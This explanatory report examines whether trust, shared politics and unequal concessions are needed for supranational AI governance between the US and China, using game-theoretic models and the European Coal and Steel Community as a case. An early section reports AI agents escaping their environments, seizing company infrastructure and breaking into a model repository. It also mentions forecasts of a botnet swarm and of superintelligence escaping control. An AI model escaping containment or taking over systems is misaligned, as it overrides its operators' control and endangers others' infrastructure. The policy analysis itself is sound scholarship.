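# Trust, shared politics and unequal concessions as conditions for supranational AI governance

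## What supranational governance is and what it is said to require

Supranational governance is rule by an international body whose decisions bind its members, or firms within them, without each government's consent to each decision. In an intergovernmental body, governments keep control, usually because decisions need unanimity or members hold a veto. Most international organisations are largely intergovernmental. The European Union is the most supranational.

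In 2026, AI companies, researchers and policy institutes proposed international bodies with some authority over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A common doubt is that states hand over real authority only when they already trust one another, share a politics, and some of them are willing to give up more than others in the short run. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, do not obviously meet any of these conditions. The more ambitious proposals are hopeless for now if the conditions are necessary, but much more feasible if the conditions merely help or if good inspection can substitute for them.

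### The powers a body can hold

*International Authority* (Hooghe et al., 2017) collects scholars' definitions of supranational organisation. The political scientist Inis Claude defined a supranational organisation as one that has achieved "substantial emancipation from the control of national governments". In the intergovernmental alternative, as Ernst Haas described it, national delegates decide under instruction, usually unanimously, with help from a weak secretariat. Some international lawyers add that a supranational body can bind people and firms directly, while an intergovernmental one acts only through its member states. This distinction matters for AI because companies do most of the work that a regulator would want to control.

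In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, Hooghe and Marks (2014) distinguish two ways states can give up control. States delegate when they hand a task to an independent secretariat, court or inspectorate. They pool authority when they surrender their vetoes and accept collective decisions. States may do much of one and little of the other, so "supranational" is a matter of degree. Hooghe et al. count a body as having authority over a state even if that state has a legal right to leave, so supranational governance does not require permanent membership.

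A practical way to classify a body is by which of six powers it holds. The table does this for the UN Security Council, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate) and the European Commission (the EU's executive).

| Power | UN Security Council | IAEA | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Can investigate disputes and appoint expert panels | Receives states' declarations of their nuclear material | Can demand documents from firms and governments |
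| Set rules | Can issue orders that bind every UN member | Publishes safety standards, which states may adopt or ignore | Proposes EU laws and writes some detailed rules itself |
| Inspect | Can create inspectorates, as it did for Iraq in 1991 | Sends inspectors to nuclear sites under agreements with each state | Can search firms' premises in competition cases |
| Decide by majority | Needs nine of fifteen votes, but five permanent members hold a veto | Yes, on a 35-member board without vetoes | Yes, among commissioners who may not take orders from governments |
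| Tax | No | No | No general power |
| Punish | Can impose sanctions and authorise force, which members carry out | Reports breaches to the Security Council and can withdraw its own help | Fines firms, and takes governments to the EU's court |

The order runs roughly from powers that governments give away easily to powers that they guard, but bodies do not always acquire them in that order. The Security Council, for example, can authorise a war but cannot raise money. For its five permanent members, the Council is in effect intergovernmental, because each can block any decision of substance. The other 188 UN members must obey orders that they may have had no part in making. An AI regulator that relied on the Council for enforcement would have the same inequality, and the United States and China could each block enforcement against themselves.

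The IAEA has achieved much with one power, inspection, and relies on others to punish violations. The European Commission has the fullest set of powers, but only in fields the EU treaties assign to it, and governments and the European Parliament still adopt its most important laws. Its forerunner in the 1950s, the High Authority for coal and steel, could also impose levies directly on firms. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes the High Authority as having real competence and being independent of direct influence from member states.

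Two organisations with a tick in the same box can have very different powers. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards that nearly every country follows, but a state that deviates only has to notify the organisation, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. This is a form of rule-setting, but it is much weaker than the European Commission's power to impose fines.

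Existing international arrangements for AI have the easy powers, near the top of the table. In the summer of 2026 the UN convened its 193 members in Geneva for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, informed by a scientific panel's first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September have no means of enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Some proposals go much further. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, for instance, recommends a body that could certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

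### Why anyone proposes such a body for AI

Part of the reason is that the risks cross borders. In spring 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their closed environments. They took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, the largest online repository of AI models (Trager 2026, in *Foreign Affairs*). The damage was small, but in September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposes slower development as the remedy. Amodei has a commercial stake in the rules, but if anything like what he forecasts happened, no government could deal with it by acting only within its own territory.

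Private companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI, and Chatham House, a London policy institute, observes that these companies are overwhelmingly in the United States and China. An agreement that left out either country would fail to cover a large part of frontier AI development.

Countries and companies also fear being the first to slow down. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that if American companies slow down and China does not, Washington may lose a strategic advantage, and that Beijing faces the same danger in reverse. Fortune (2026) reported in July that companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time, because a company that slowed alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals.

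Game theorists would call this an assurance problem if each side prefers mutual restraint and holds back from it only because it doesn't trust the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a harsher label, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. How much trust could achieve depends partly on which description fits.

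### Trust, shared politics and asymmetric concession

Trust here means a party's belief, held as a probability, that another will keep its side of a bargain when it could gain by breaking it. Treating trust as a probability follows a usage in economics that Furlong describes, in which people form subjective probabilities about what others will do. The definition is strict because it covers only cases where the other party could gain by breaking the bargain. The international relations scholar Wheeler quotes a looser definition from Aaron Hoffman, which requires only a prediction that the other side will do no harm when one's interests depend on its behaviour. Under that definition, a government "trusts" a rival to obey a treaty that already suits the rival, which makes trust too easy to meet to be an interesting condition.

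The strict definition also separates trust from confidence based on verification, the means by which parties check that others comply. Suppose one government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that another would honour a limit on AI training if cheating paid and nobody could see it. Its trust is 0.3. Now add inspectors who would probably catch a breach, and penalties heavy enough that cheating no longer pays. The first government may raise its estimate of compliance to 90 per cent, and reasonably so, but its trust has not moved. The extra 60 points are confidence in the inspectors and the penalties, and they vanish if the inspectors go home. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

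Whether trust or the agreement comes first is less clear. Hoffman, in *Building Trust*, argues that trusting relationships emerge in response to agreements, provided these guarantee governments a voice in common decisions and offer concessions that calm opponents at home. One objection is that governments would not sign such an agreement without some existing trust. Both claims could be true if signing requires a little trust and the agreement then builds more.

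Shared politics means parties, legislatures, courts, publics or values that cross borders enough for the losers of a common decision to accept it. It differs from trust. Rival parties in a stable democracy may distrust each other and still hand over power after an election, while two hostile governments may rely on each other over one narrow matter without any common institutions. Shared politics is also more than a shared interest. Two states that both want to avoid a catastrophe have a reason to bargain, but that interest alone does not give them a reason to accept being outvoted.

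The closest idea in the research literature is "community", which Hooghe, Lenz and Marks (2019) use in *A Theory of International Organization* to mean shared norms and a sense of common identity. They warn that a close community also tends to separate itself sharply from outsiders. An AI body founded on democracies' shared values might therefore hold together better but be harder for China to join.

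An asymmetric concession is a burden that one party bears earlier or more heavily than the others, in return for gains that come later or are shared. For example, a country might open its laboratories to inspectors a year before its rival does, or a leading state might accept a limit that places no burden on the states behind it. The other parties may offer a side payment, such as money or access to technology, to reduce the loss.

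A concession differs from permanent inequality in that the imbalance should end, or the party that gave more should get something back, at some point or after some event. That party also needs a reason to believe this will happen. The vetoes of the Security Council's permanent members have no such end point. The two sides will often disagree about whether an arrangement is a concession or a permanent inequality. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". An American official could see those controls as a precaution for a dangerous period, while a Chinese official could reasonably see them as a plan to keep China behind.

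Concessions and shared politics are linked. Hooghe and colleagues argue that community sustains "diffuse reciprocity", in which parties do each other favours without specifying when a favour must be returned or exactly what would count as equal. If that is right, states with little in common can still make unequal concessions, but they will have to write down the terms of repayment, and they will find it much harder to strike a bargain whose gains are distant or hard to value.

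### Three claims about what is necessary

The strong claim is that states cannot found a supranational body without all three conditions. Stafford Cripps, the British Chancellor of the Exchequer, came close to claiming this about shared politics in 1950. He told the House of Commons that Britain would stay out of talks on a European coal and steel authority because such a scheme could hardly work among democracies unless "complete political federation" came first; Hooghe and colleagues reproduce the speech. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who had proposed the authority, expected the opposite sequence. In *The Declaration of 9 May 1950*, he hoped that common economic interests would be the "leaven" from which a deeper community might grow between old enemies.

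The weak claim is that the three conditions determine how much authority a body can hold and whether it lasts. Hooghe and colleagues offer the best theoretical support for this claim. In their account, states build organisations because they benefit from cooperating on a large scale, and community shapes the form those organisations take. States with shared norms can sign an open-ended contract and work out the details later. States without shared norms can still cooperate, however different they are, if they specify a narrow task as completely as possible.

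The statistical evidence for this theory covers 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010. A model based on the type of contract and on shared norms accounts for more than half of the variation in how many policy fields an organisation covers. This is little direct evidence about whether organisations survive, or about organisations with one very strong power in one field. The study also includes the caveat that the whole period amounts to a single case, the liberal order after the Second World War. For AI, the theory implies that rivals would need a precise, narrow treaty, which is awkward because precise technical thresholds may go out of date quickly.

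The rival claim is that interests and verification are enough. Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, accepts that Washington and Beijing will not agree soon on privacy, censorship or military use, but argues that they need only agree on preventing catastrophe. They could settle in advance on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on what each side would then slow or pause. Wagman thinks perfect verification is impossible, but that cheating only has to be detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that compliance becomes the rational choice.

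Nuclear history lends this some support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. That explanation does not require goodwill or shared political institutions.

Accepting verification is itself a concession. An inspector who can confirm that a company has stopped training a model may also learn how the company trains it. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation, in which sharing the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust because each side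 risked exposing sensitive information. So verification may require a little of the trust it is meant to replace. How much depends on whether engineers can build checks that reveal little beyond compliance.

Different evidence would count against each of the three claims. A single supranational body founded without one of the conditions would refute the strong claim. A successful treaty between enemies would not refute it if each kept its veto, because that treaty created nothing supranational. A few exceptions would not refute the weak claim, but a pattern in which bodies with little trust or shared politics hold as much power as the rest, and for as long, would. The rival claim becomes doubtful if states with a clear common interest and workable inspection still refuse to bind themselves.

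### Five questions for every case

Cases as different as a coal market and a missile treaty become comparable if each has to answer the same questions.

1. What power moved? The answer names the powers in the table that governments actually gave up, and whether they kept a veto.
2. What trust existed beforehand? Only trust from before the agreement counts as a condition for it.
3. What politics did the parties share? This covers common institutions as well as values, and whether the losers of a vote had reason to accept the result.
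4. Who gave up what, and when? The timing shows whether an unequal burden was a concession with a return or a lasting inequality.
5. What happened under strain? A body that nobody has tested may have less authority than its treaty suggests.

The question about trust is the hardest to answer. If we infer that the parties trusted each other because their agreement worked, the theory that successful agreements require trust becomes true by definition. Better evidence comes from before the signing, such as what officials wrote privately about the other side, what they insisted on inspecting, and which escape clauses they demanded. Even this evidence can mislead, since a government that trusts its partner may still ask for inspectors to satisfy a sceptical legislature at home.

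## How trust and unequal concessions affect the choice to cooperate

A government that fears slowing down alone may still slow down, depending on how likely it thinks its rival is to do the same and how much it would lose if it were wrong. Simple game theory makes this precise and shows when trust does not help.

### How much confidence restraint requires

Suppose two governments each value mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, mutual racing at 2 and restraint alone at 0. This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. A government would hold back if it were sure the other would, because 4 beats 3, but it would race if it were sure the other would race, because 2 beats 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither government can do better by changing course alone.

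Let *p* be the probability one government assigns to the other holding back. Restraint is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 2/3. Two governments that each put the other's restraint at 60 per cent would therefore both race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint and neither means the other any harm.

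Verification can lower this threshold by making misplaced trust less harmful. If inspectors report cheating early, a government that held back alone can restart its own programme before it falls far behind. If this raises the payoff of holding back alone from 0 to 1.5, the threshold falls to 1/3. Inspectors may also raise *p* by deterring cheating.

If racing alone yields 5, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and no level of trust is enough to secure cooperation. Certainty that the other state will hold back only makes cheating more attractive. A penalty greater than 1 solves this by bringing the payoff from racing alone below 4, and a penalty of 2 restores the original game. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalties must be twice as large to have the same effect. A fine can serve as the penalty, but the fear of losing the benefits of later cooperation may also lead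 a state to hold back.

| Situation | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Lowest probability at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| With early warning from inspectors | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a certain penalty of 2 for racing alone | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

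### Which game AI is

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a "trust dilemma", their name for an assurance game. They start from two assumptions held by those who want the United States to race, namely that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. They argue that, on those assumptions, even the leader in the race is in great danger. Its rival might attack its data centres to stop the project. A system able to defeat the world's armies might escape control. If the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own democracy. A state that expected its rival to abstain would therefore have no reason to build superintelligence.

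Katzke and Futerman illustrate the choice with payoffs to a government of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their table seems to swap the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

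This result depends on valuing racing alone at only 2. An official who believed that the United States could control the system and keep its advantage might value it at 12, and then no amount of trust would make cooperation the better choice. Katzke and Futerman also show how fear can drive a race among people who accept the danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the United States regards losing control and being at China's mercy as equally bad, it will build one.

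*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also treats the race as an assurance game, with the four outcomes in the same order as in the first example above. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also describe a stag hunt, but they do so because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, so both can gain from cooperation. That is a reason to expect shared gains, but it does not rule out that a country would gain more by cheating.

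*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) presents a bleaker model. In each round, unsafe development yields 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while mutual safety yields 1. Each round is therefore a game of Deadlock, in which both players prefer the race and so have nothing to negotiate. A dilemma arises only over the whole contest, as the risk of disaster accumulates. Two safe players can expect a total of 59, while two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The pair therefore does better by staying safe once the total risk passes about 13 per cent, although unsafe development remains tempting in every round.

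*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can pause or race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The game they face depends on what their governments believe. If governments think that losing control would be terrible enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear it less than a rival's victory, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these two cases, they face an assurance game, the only case in which trust settles the outcome. The model also includes a lopsided case, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

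Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because fear of uncontrolled AI is rising. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which reflect the views of scientists and the public more than those of the people who would decide.

The choice to cooperate may also depend on what the two sides are asked to restrain. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is roughly right, an international body could spread safety practices with little more than reassurance, but would need penalties to enforce a cap on capabilities. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and the two governments may not agree on them. Washington could prefer restraint as long as Beijing also held back, but race because it believes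 Beijing would race either way.

### An unequal concession as an investment

So far both sides have given up the same thing at the same time. An asymmetric concession is more like an investment, with a loss now and an uncertain return later. Suppose a state loses 3 a year for three years and then gains 2 every year after that. Its discount factor is 0.9, so it values a gain or loss next year at nine tenths of the same amount today. In today's terms, the losses add up to 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13, and the gains, which begin in the fourth year, are worth 14.58.

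The state should therefore make the concession only if it thinks the gains are at least 56 per cent likely to arrive. For that to happen, the partner must be honest, the agreement must survive changes of government on both sides, and the forecast of the gains must be right.

A side payment of 1 a year during the first three years cuts the cost to 5.42 and the required probability to 37 per cent. The partner is no more trustworthy, but the giver has less to lose because part of the return arrives while it is still bearing the cost.

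Patience matters at least as much as trust. A government with a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9 would give up 7.32 for gains worth only 5.12, so it should refuse even if it trusts its partner completely. With the side payment, it would need to be 95 per cent sure of its partner. A leader who faces an election before the gains begin may well discount this heavily, so a concession that is good for the country can still be bad for the leader.

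### Whether trust has to come first

The political scientist Karl Deutsch and colleagues gave the classic argument for community in their 1957 book *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*. They studied how groups of states came to form a "security community", whose members confidently expect to settle their disputes without war. In some of these communities the states stayed separate, which required compatible values, responsiveness to each other's needs and the ability to predict each other's behaviour. Others merged under a common government, which required much more, including a shared way of life and dense ties between the populations. A supranational AI body lies between the two, since its members would remain independent but obey a common authority in one field.

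Rathbun (2011), in *Before Hegemony*, argues more directly that trust comes before institutions and makes it possible to build them. He means generalized trust, a belief that others are trustworthy in general, rather than strategic trust, which rests on information about another state's interests. He develops the argument in *Trust in International Cooperation*, a book about American multilateralism in which people in the same circumstances choose differently because their generalized trust differs. If he is right, an AI treaty could be possible under one American president and impossible under the next, even if nothing changed in China. Hooghe and Marks make the more modest claim that community affects how open-ended a contract states can sign, not whether they can cooperate at all.

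Robert Keohane replies in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions produce much of the cooperation usually credited to trust. They make information easier to get, keep track of who has complied and give each state a reputation to lose. Kupchan, in *How Enemies Become Friends*, quotes Keohane as saying that "joining a regime changes calculations of long-run self-interest". In the assurance game, an institution can change both the payoffs and the probability that the other side will cooperate, so it may lead two states to hold back when they would otherwise race.

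*The Choice for Europe*, Andrew Moravcsik's 1998 study of the main European bargains from the 1950s to the Maastricht treaty, argues that governments wanted mostly economic gains and bargained hard over them. They then gave up vetoes and handed tasks to common institutions because they doubted that everyone would otherwise keep the deal. On this view, supranational authority is partly a substitute for trust, and states should want more of it where the temptation to cheat is greater. But the bargains he studied were among countries that already had a working coal and steel community, so they are weak evidence about rivals with no shared institutions.

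Ernst Haas drew a different lesson from that earlier community, which was that shared politics could follow integration. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he argued that parties, unions and business groups shifted some of their loyalties and expectations to the new institutions once those institutions had power over things the groups cared about.

*International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* presents a formal model in which states hand decisions to an international organisation only if their aims are already fairly close and they are fairly sure of each other's preferences. This result counts against the idea that states delegate because they distrust each other. However, the model covers states trying to coordinate their policies, each of which would like the common policy to be closer to its own, whereas Moravcsik was concerned with states that agree on a policy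 and are tempted to break it. An AI body would have to deal with both problems, because Washington and Beijing disagree about what the rules should be and each doubts that the other would obey them.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks if trust is a matter of degree. An institution that lowers the threshold of trust needed for cooperation from 2/3 to 1/3 makes cooperation possible for states that trust each other moderately, but two states that each saw a 10 per cent chance of the other showing restraint would still race.

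### How a concession can create trust

If trust is below the threshold, one side may be able to raise it by showing restraint first. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, developed a strategy for this during the Cold War. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (The Harvard Crimson, 1961) reports that he told a Harvard audience the superpowers' habit of answering every military move was a reason for hope, because if each side copied the other's threats, it might also copy the other's restraint.

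The American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reproduces the rules from his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. Under these rules, a government should announce each step publicly before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy and invite the other side to respond in some way. It should keep going for a considerable time even without a response, but take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

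In the investment example, graduation lowers the required probability from 56 to 32 per cent if the giver can tell after one year whether its partner is doing its part, and can stop if it isn't. The giver then loses 3 instead of 8.13 to a bad partner. This assumes that a partner who behaves well in the first year will go on doing so. The arms control researcher Bidgood reports Wheeler's objection that nothing in Osgood's strategy ensures this as the stakes and the temptation grow. She also notes that Osgood's 1980 revision put much more weight on protecting the side that goes first.

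The usual example of Osgood's strategy is from June 1963, when President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of the speech negotiators had agreed on a hotline. Kennedy may not have been following Osgood's strategy, however. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* reports that Kennedy knew Osgood's book, but that McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, did not hear of the strategy until many years later and thought Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Clinton St. Quarterly notes that neither side gave up anything that limited its future options. The thaw had begun to stall by autumn, as West Germany objected and an American election approached.

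Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) explains why the size of a concession matters when a state does not know whether its rival would return cooperation or exploit it. A concession is informative only if a trustworthy state is more willing to risk it than an untrustworthy one. Suppose a government thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its rival is trustworthy. It expects a trustworthy rival to make a certain concession 80 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one to make it 20 per cent of the time. If the rival makes the concession, the government should raise its estimate to two thirds, which is just enough for restraint in the first assurance game. If both kinds of rival would make the concession equally often, the estimate should not change.

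A token gesture doesn't show that a state is trustworthy, because an untrustworthy state will make it too, in the hope of a bigger gain later. A very large concession is too dangerous even for a trustworthy state. Kydd shows that a concession of some size in between always works, however low trust is at first, though states that distrust each other more have to start with a smaller one.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played a two-round game for money. Trustworthy players did best by returning cooperation and the others by exploiting it, and each player knew only the odds that their partner was trustworthy. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, less than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves came from trustworthy players. When it was worth twice as much, the share was nearly 85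 per cent, but fewer trustworthy players risked cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first had been of intermediate value, as Kydd's theory predicts.

Low initial trust, however, reduced cooperation far more than the theory predicts. When players began with a one-in-three chance of facing a trustworthy partner, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, not heads of government, but Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, so the shortfall is hard to dismiss. Trust was not strictly necessary for cooperation, but it made a great difference, which fits the weak claim better than the strong one.

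In historical cases ranging from the Iroquois Confederation to Argentina and Brazil, Kupchan finds that reconciliation begins when one side makes an unambiguous concession that requires a real sacrifice and is preferably hard to reverse. Repeated exchanges follow. What he calls trust appears only in a third phase, as officials, firms and citizens of the two countries deal with each other regularly. However, the country making the first concession still needs some sign that its rival is not bent on conquest.

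The stronger state usually makes the first concession, because it can better withstand having the concession exploited and its rival is less likely to mistake the move for surrender. For AI, this would suggest that the first concession come from whichever country is ahead. But this could be risky, because in the lopsided case of Roussel and colleagues' model, the leader's pause is what gives the laggard its chance.

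Kupchan is less encouraging about shared politics. In the first chapter of *How Enemies Become Friends*, excerpted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he concludes that lasting reconciliation requires compatible social orders and a sense of common culture, but not democracy. Britain made a lasting friend of the United States after 1895 but not of Japan. However, Kupchan is explaining a peace so deep that the parties stop planning for war with each other, so he leaves out the long Soviet-American peace, which rested on deterrence. Rivals could sign a narrow AI treaty without meeting his conditions, but they would find it harder to go on to form a body whose members can be outvoted.

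A concession also has to persuade more than the rival government. *Price of Peace* (2020) used the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran to test how members of the American public respond to costly signals. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so opinion polarised. A Chinese concession on AI could similarly reassure Americans who already favoured a deal without persuading the sceptics in Congress.

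### Relative gains and promises that expire

This assumes that each state cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that states also worry about gaps between their payoffs, because a partner that gains more now may become a stronger enemy later. He wrote a state's satisfaction as V − k(W − V), where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much the state minds a gap.

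A little of this concern is enough to turn the first assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint is still worth 4, since there is no gap, but racing alone is now worth 3 + 3k, because the racer also values being 3 ahead. Racing alone is therefore worth more than mutual restraint once k exceeds 1/3. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, k would have to exceed 4. So the fear of falling behind does less harm to cooperation when both sides believe that even the winner of a race would do badly.

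Concern about relative gains is a particular obstacle to unequal concessions, because one side deliberately gives up more than the other. A side payment to that side can narrow the gap, but the most natural one in AI is access to chips or models, which could help the recipient catch up in the same field where the other side fears losing its lead.

Commitment problems can prevent a bargain even when both sides are honest about their present intentions. James Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a rising state may be unable to promise credibly that it won't use its future strength. Its weakening rival may then prefer to fight now, even though a lasting settlement would leave both better off. Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), concluding that bargaining tends to break down before large, rapid shifts in power.

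In the investment example, if the partner will be strong enough to stop paying after ten years, the gains are worth 9.50 instead of 14.58, and the giver must be 86 per cent sure of receiving them for the concession to be worth making. If the gains would last only five years, they are worth 5.97 and the concession is never worth making. Knowing and liking the other country's present leaders helps little, because the promise has to bind whoever holds power later.

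A superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive military advantage would be an extreme case. The leading state might promise in good faith to share the benefits, but after the breakthrough nobody could make it do so. Kydd's textbook, *International Relations Theory*, starts from the assumption that states can commit only to what they want to do anyway or can enforce on each other by threatening punishment. A state that concedes first would therefore do well to get much of what it was promised in return before power shifts, or to keep control of something it can withdraw. An international body could hold the stronger state to its promise only if that state would lose more than it gained by defying the body.

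## The European Coal and Steel Community, 1950 to 1959

On 9 May 1950, five years after the war in Europe ended, Robert Schuman proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a single High Authority whose decisions would bind both countries. The proposal was open to other European countries, and Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands joined them in founding the European Coal and Steel Community, Europe's first supranational body. France and Germany had fought three wars in eighty years, so the Community looks like good evidence that enemies can share authority before they trust each other.

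Armies and reconstruction both depended on coal and steel, and French steelworks needed coal from the Ruhr, West Germany's main industrial region. In April 1949 the United States, Britain, France and the Benelux countries set up the International Authority for the Ruhr to supervise the region's coal and steel. France could not rely on these controls for long, as Poelmans explains in *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC*. The United States wanted a strong West Germany to resist the Soviet Union, and had been raising the limits on German industry since 1947. The Western powers were to discuss the matter in London on 10 May 1950, and had asked France to bring a solution. Jean Monnet, the official in charge of France's economic plan, thought that if France arrived without one, the Americans would probably raise the limits on German steel again or abolish them.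 He and Schuman proposed the pool the day before the meeting.

### What the High Authority could do

The six governments signed the *Treaty constituting the European Coal and Steel Community* in Paris on 18 April 1951. It created a High Authority of nine members, with at most two from any one country. The members decided by majority, could not take instructions from governments, and made decisions that bound firms directly.

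The High Authority could tax coal and steel production at up to 1 per cent of its average value, or more if two thirds of the governments agreed. It could demand information from firms, send inspectors with the same rights as national tax inspectors, and fine a firm up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for knowingly giving false information. It had to consult the governments before setting maximum prices, but it did not need their consent. Cartels and most mergers needed its permission, and it could order firms to undo an illegal merger. A cartel that restricted production risked a fine of 10 per cent of its members' annual turnover.

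The High Authority's power over investment was weaker. It could not tell a steel company what to build, but it could require the company to submit its plans in advance. If a plan depended on subsidies or protection that the treaty prohibited, the High Authority could forbid the company to finance it with outside funds.

When the High Authority imposed a fine, a national minister only had to certify that the decision was genuine, and the country's ordinary legal system then enforced it. The High Authority had much less power over governments. If one broke the rules, it could withhold payments or let the other members retaliate, but only if two thirds of the Council of Ministers, where each government had one seat, agreed. If these penalties failed, it could only take the matter back to the Council.

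The Council of Ministers also had to approve some of the High Authority's most drastic measures, including limits on production. In PACE's *Situation of the Community* (1953), a report to the Council of Europe's assembly, the High Authority stressed that the ministers would take such decisions by majority, without a veto. But the treaty required unanimity for some decisions, such as admitting a new member.

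An Assembly of 78 national parliamentarians could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote, but could not amend or block individual decisions. A Court of seven judges could annul decisions at the request of a government or, in narrower circumstances, a firm. De Feo (2015), in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*, finds that the High Authority was less independent in practice than on paper, because it constantly consulted the Council and sought its agreement beforehand.

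### Who gave up what

The treaty and its transitional rules spread the costs unevenly, but put limits on most of them.

| Country | What it accepted | Limit on the cost | What it got in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | The end of Allied control of the Ruhr, and West Germany as an equal | French coal output would not have to fall by more than a million tons a year while Community output held up | Equal access to Ruhr coal and a share in supervising German industry |
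| West Germany | The break-up of its coal cartel and largest steel groups, and a levy on its mines to help weaker ones | The levy shrank every year and ended after five | Equal status, and an end to controls that applied only to Germany |
| Netherlands | The same levy on its mines | The same | Free access to a market of 155 million consumers |
| Belgium | Foreign competition for its high-cost mines | Output would not have to fall by more than 3 per cent a year while Community output held up | Money to lower its coal prices |
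| Italy | Foreign competition for its coking plants and Sardinian mines | Duties on coke fell in steps over five years | Up to two years of outside aid for the mines |

France made the most striking concession, but it gave up control that it expected to lose anyway, which greatly reduced the risk. In the earlier investment example, the required probability would fall from 56 to 28 per cent if the state expected to lose half of what it was conceding even without a deal. France also acted while it still had something to trade. A few years later, West Germany might have regained control of its steel industry without accepting a High Authority.

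West German firms paid the largest share of the general levy, which financed the Community's work. They paid $20.3 million in the thirteen months to January 1954, or 47 per cent of the total (ECSC, 1954). France and the Saar, a German coal region then in economic union with France, together paid 30 per cent. West Germany's larger share was hardly an unequal concession, because the levy was a uniform tax on output and West German firms produced the most.

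Under the *Convention containing the Transitional Provisions*, an annex to the treaty, the High Authority charged a compensation levy, or "perequation" levy, on coal mines in countries with below-average costs and used the money to help mines that could not yet compete. The levy could not exceed 1.5 per cent of a mine's receipts in the first year, and this ceiling fell by 0.3 percentage points a year, to 0.3 per cent in the fifth and last year. A mine with steady receipts would therefore lose at most 4.5 per cent of one year's receipts over the five years. The governments of the countries receiving help had to pay at least as much themselves.

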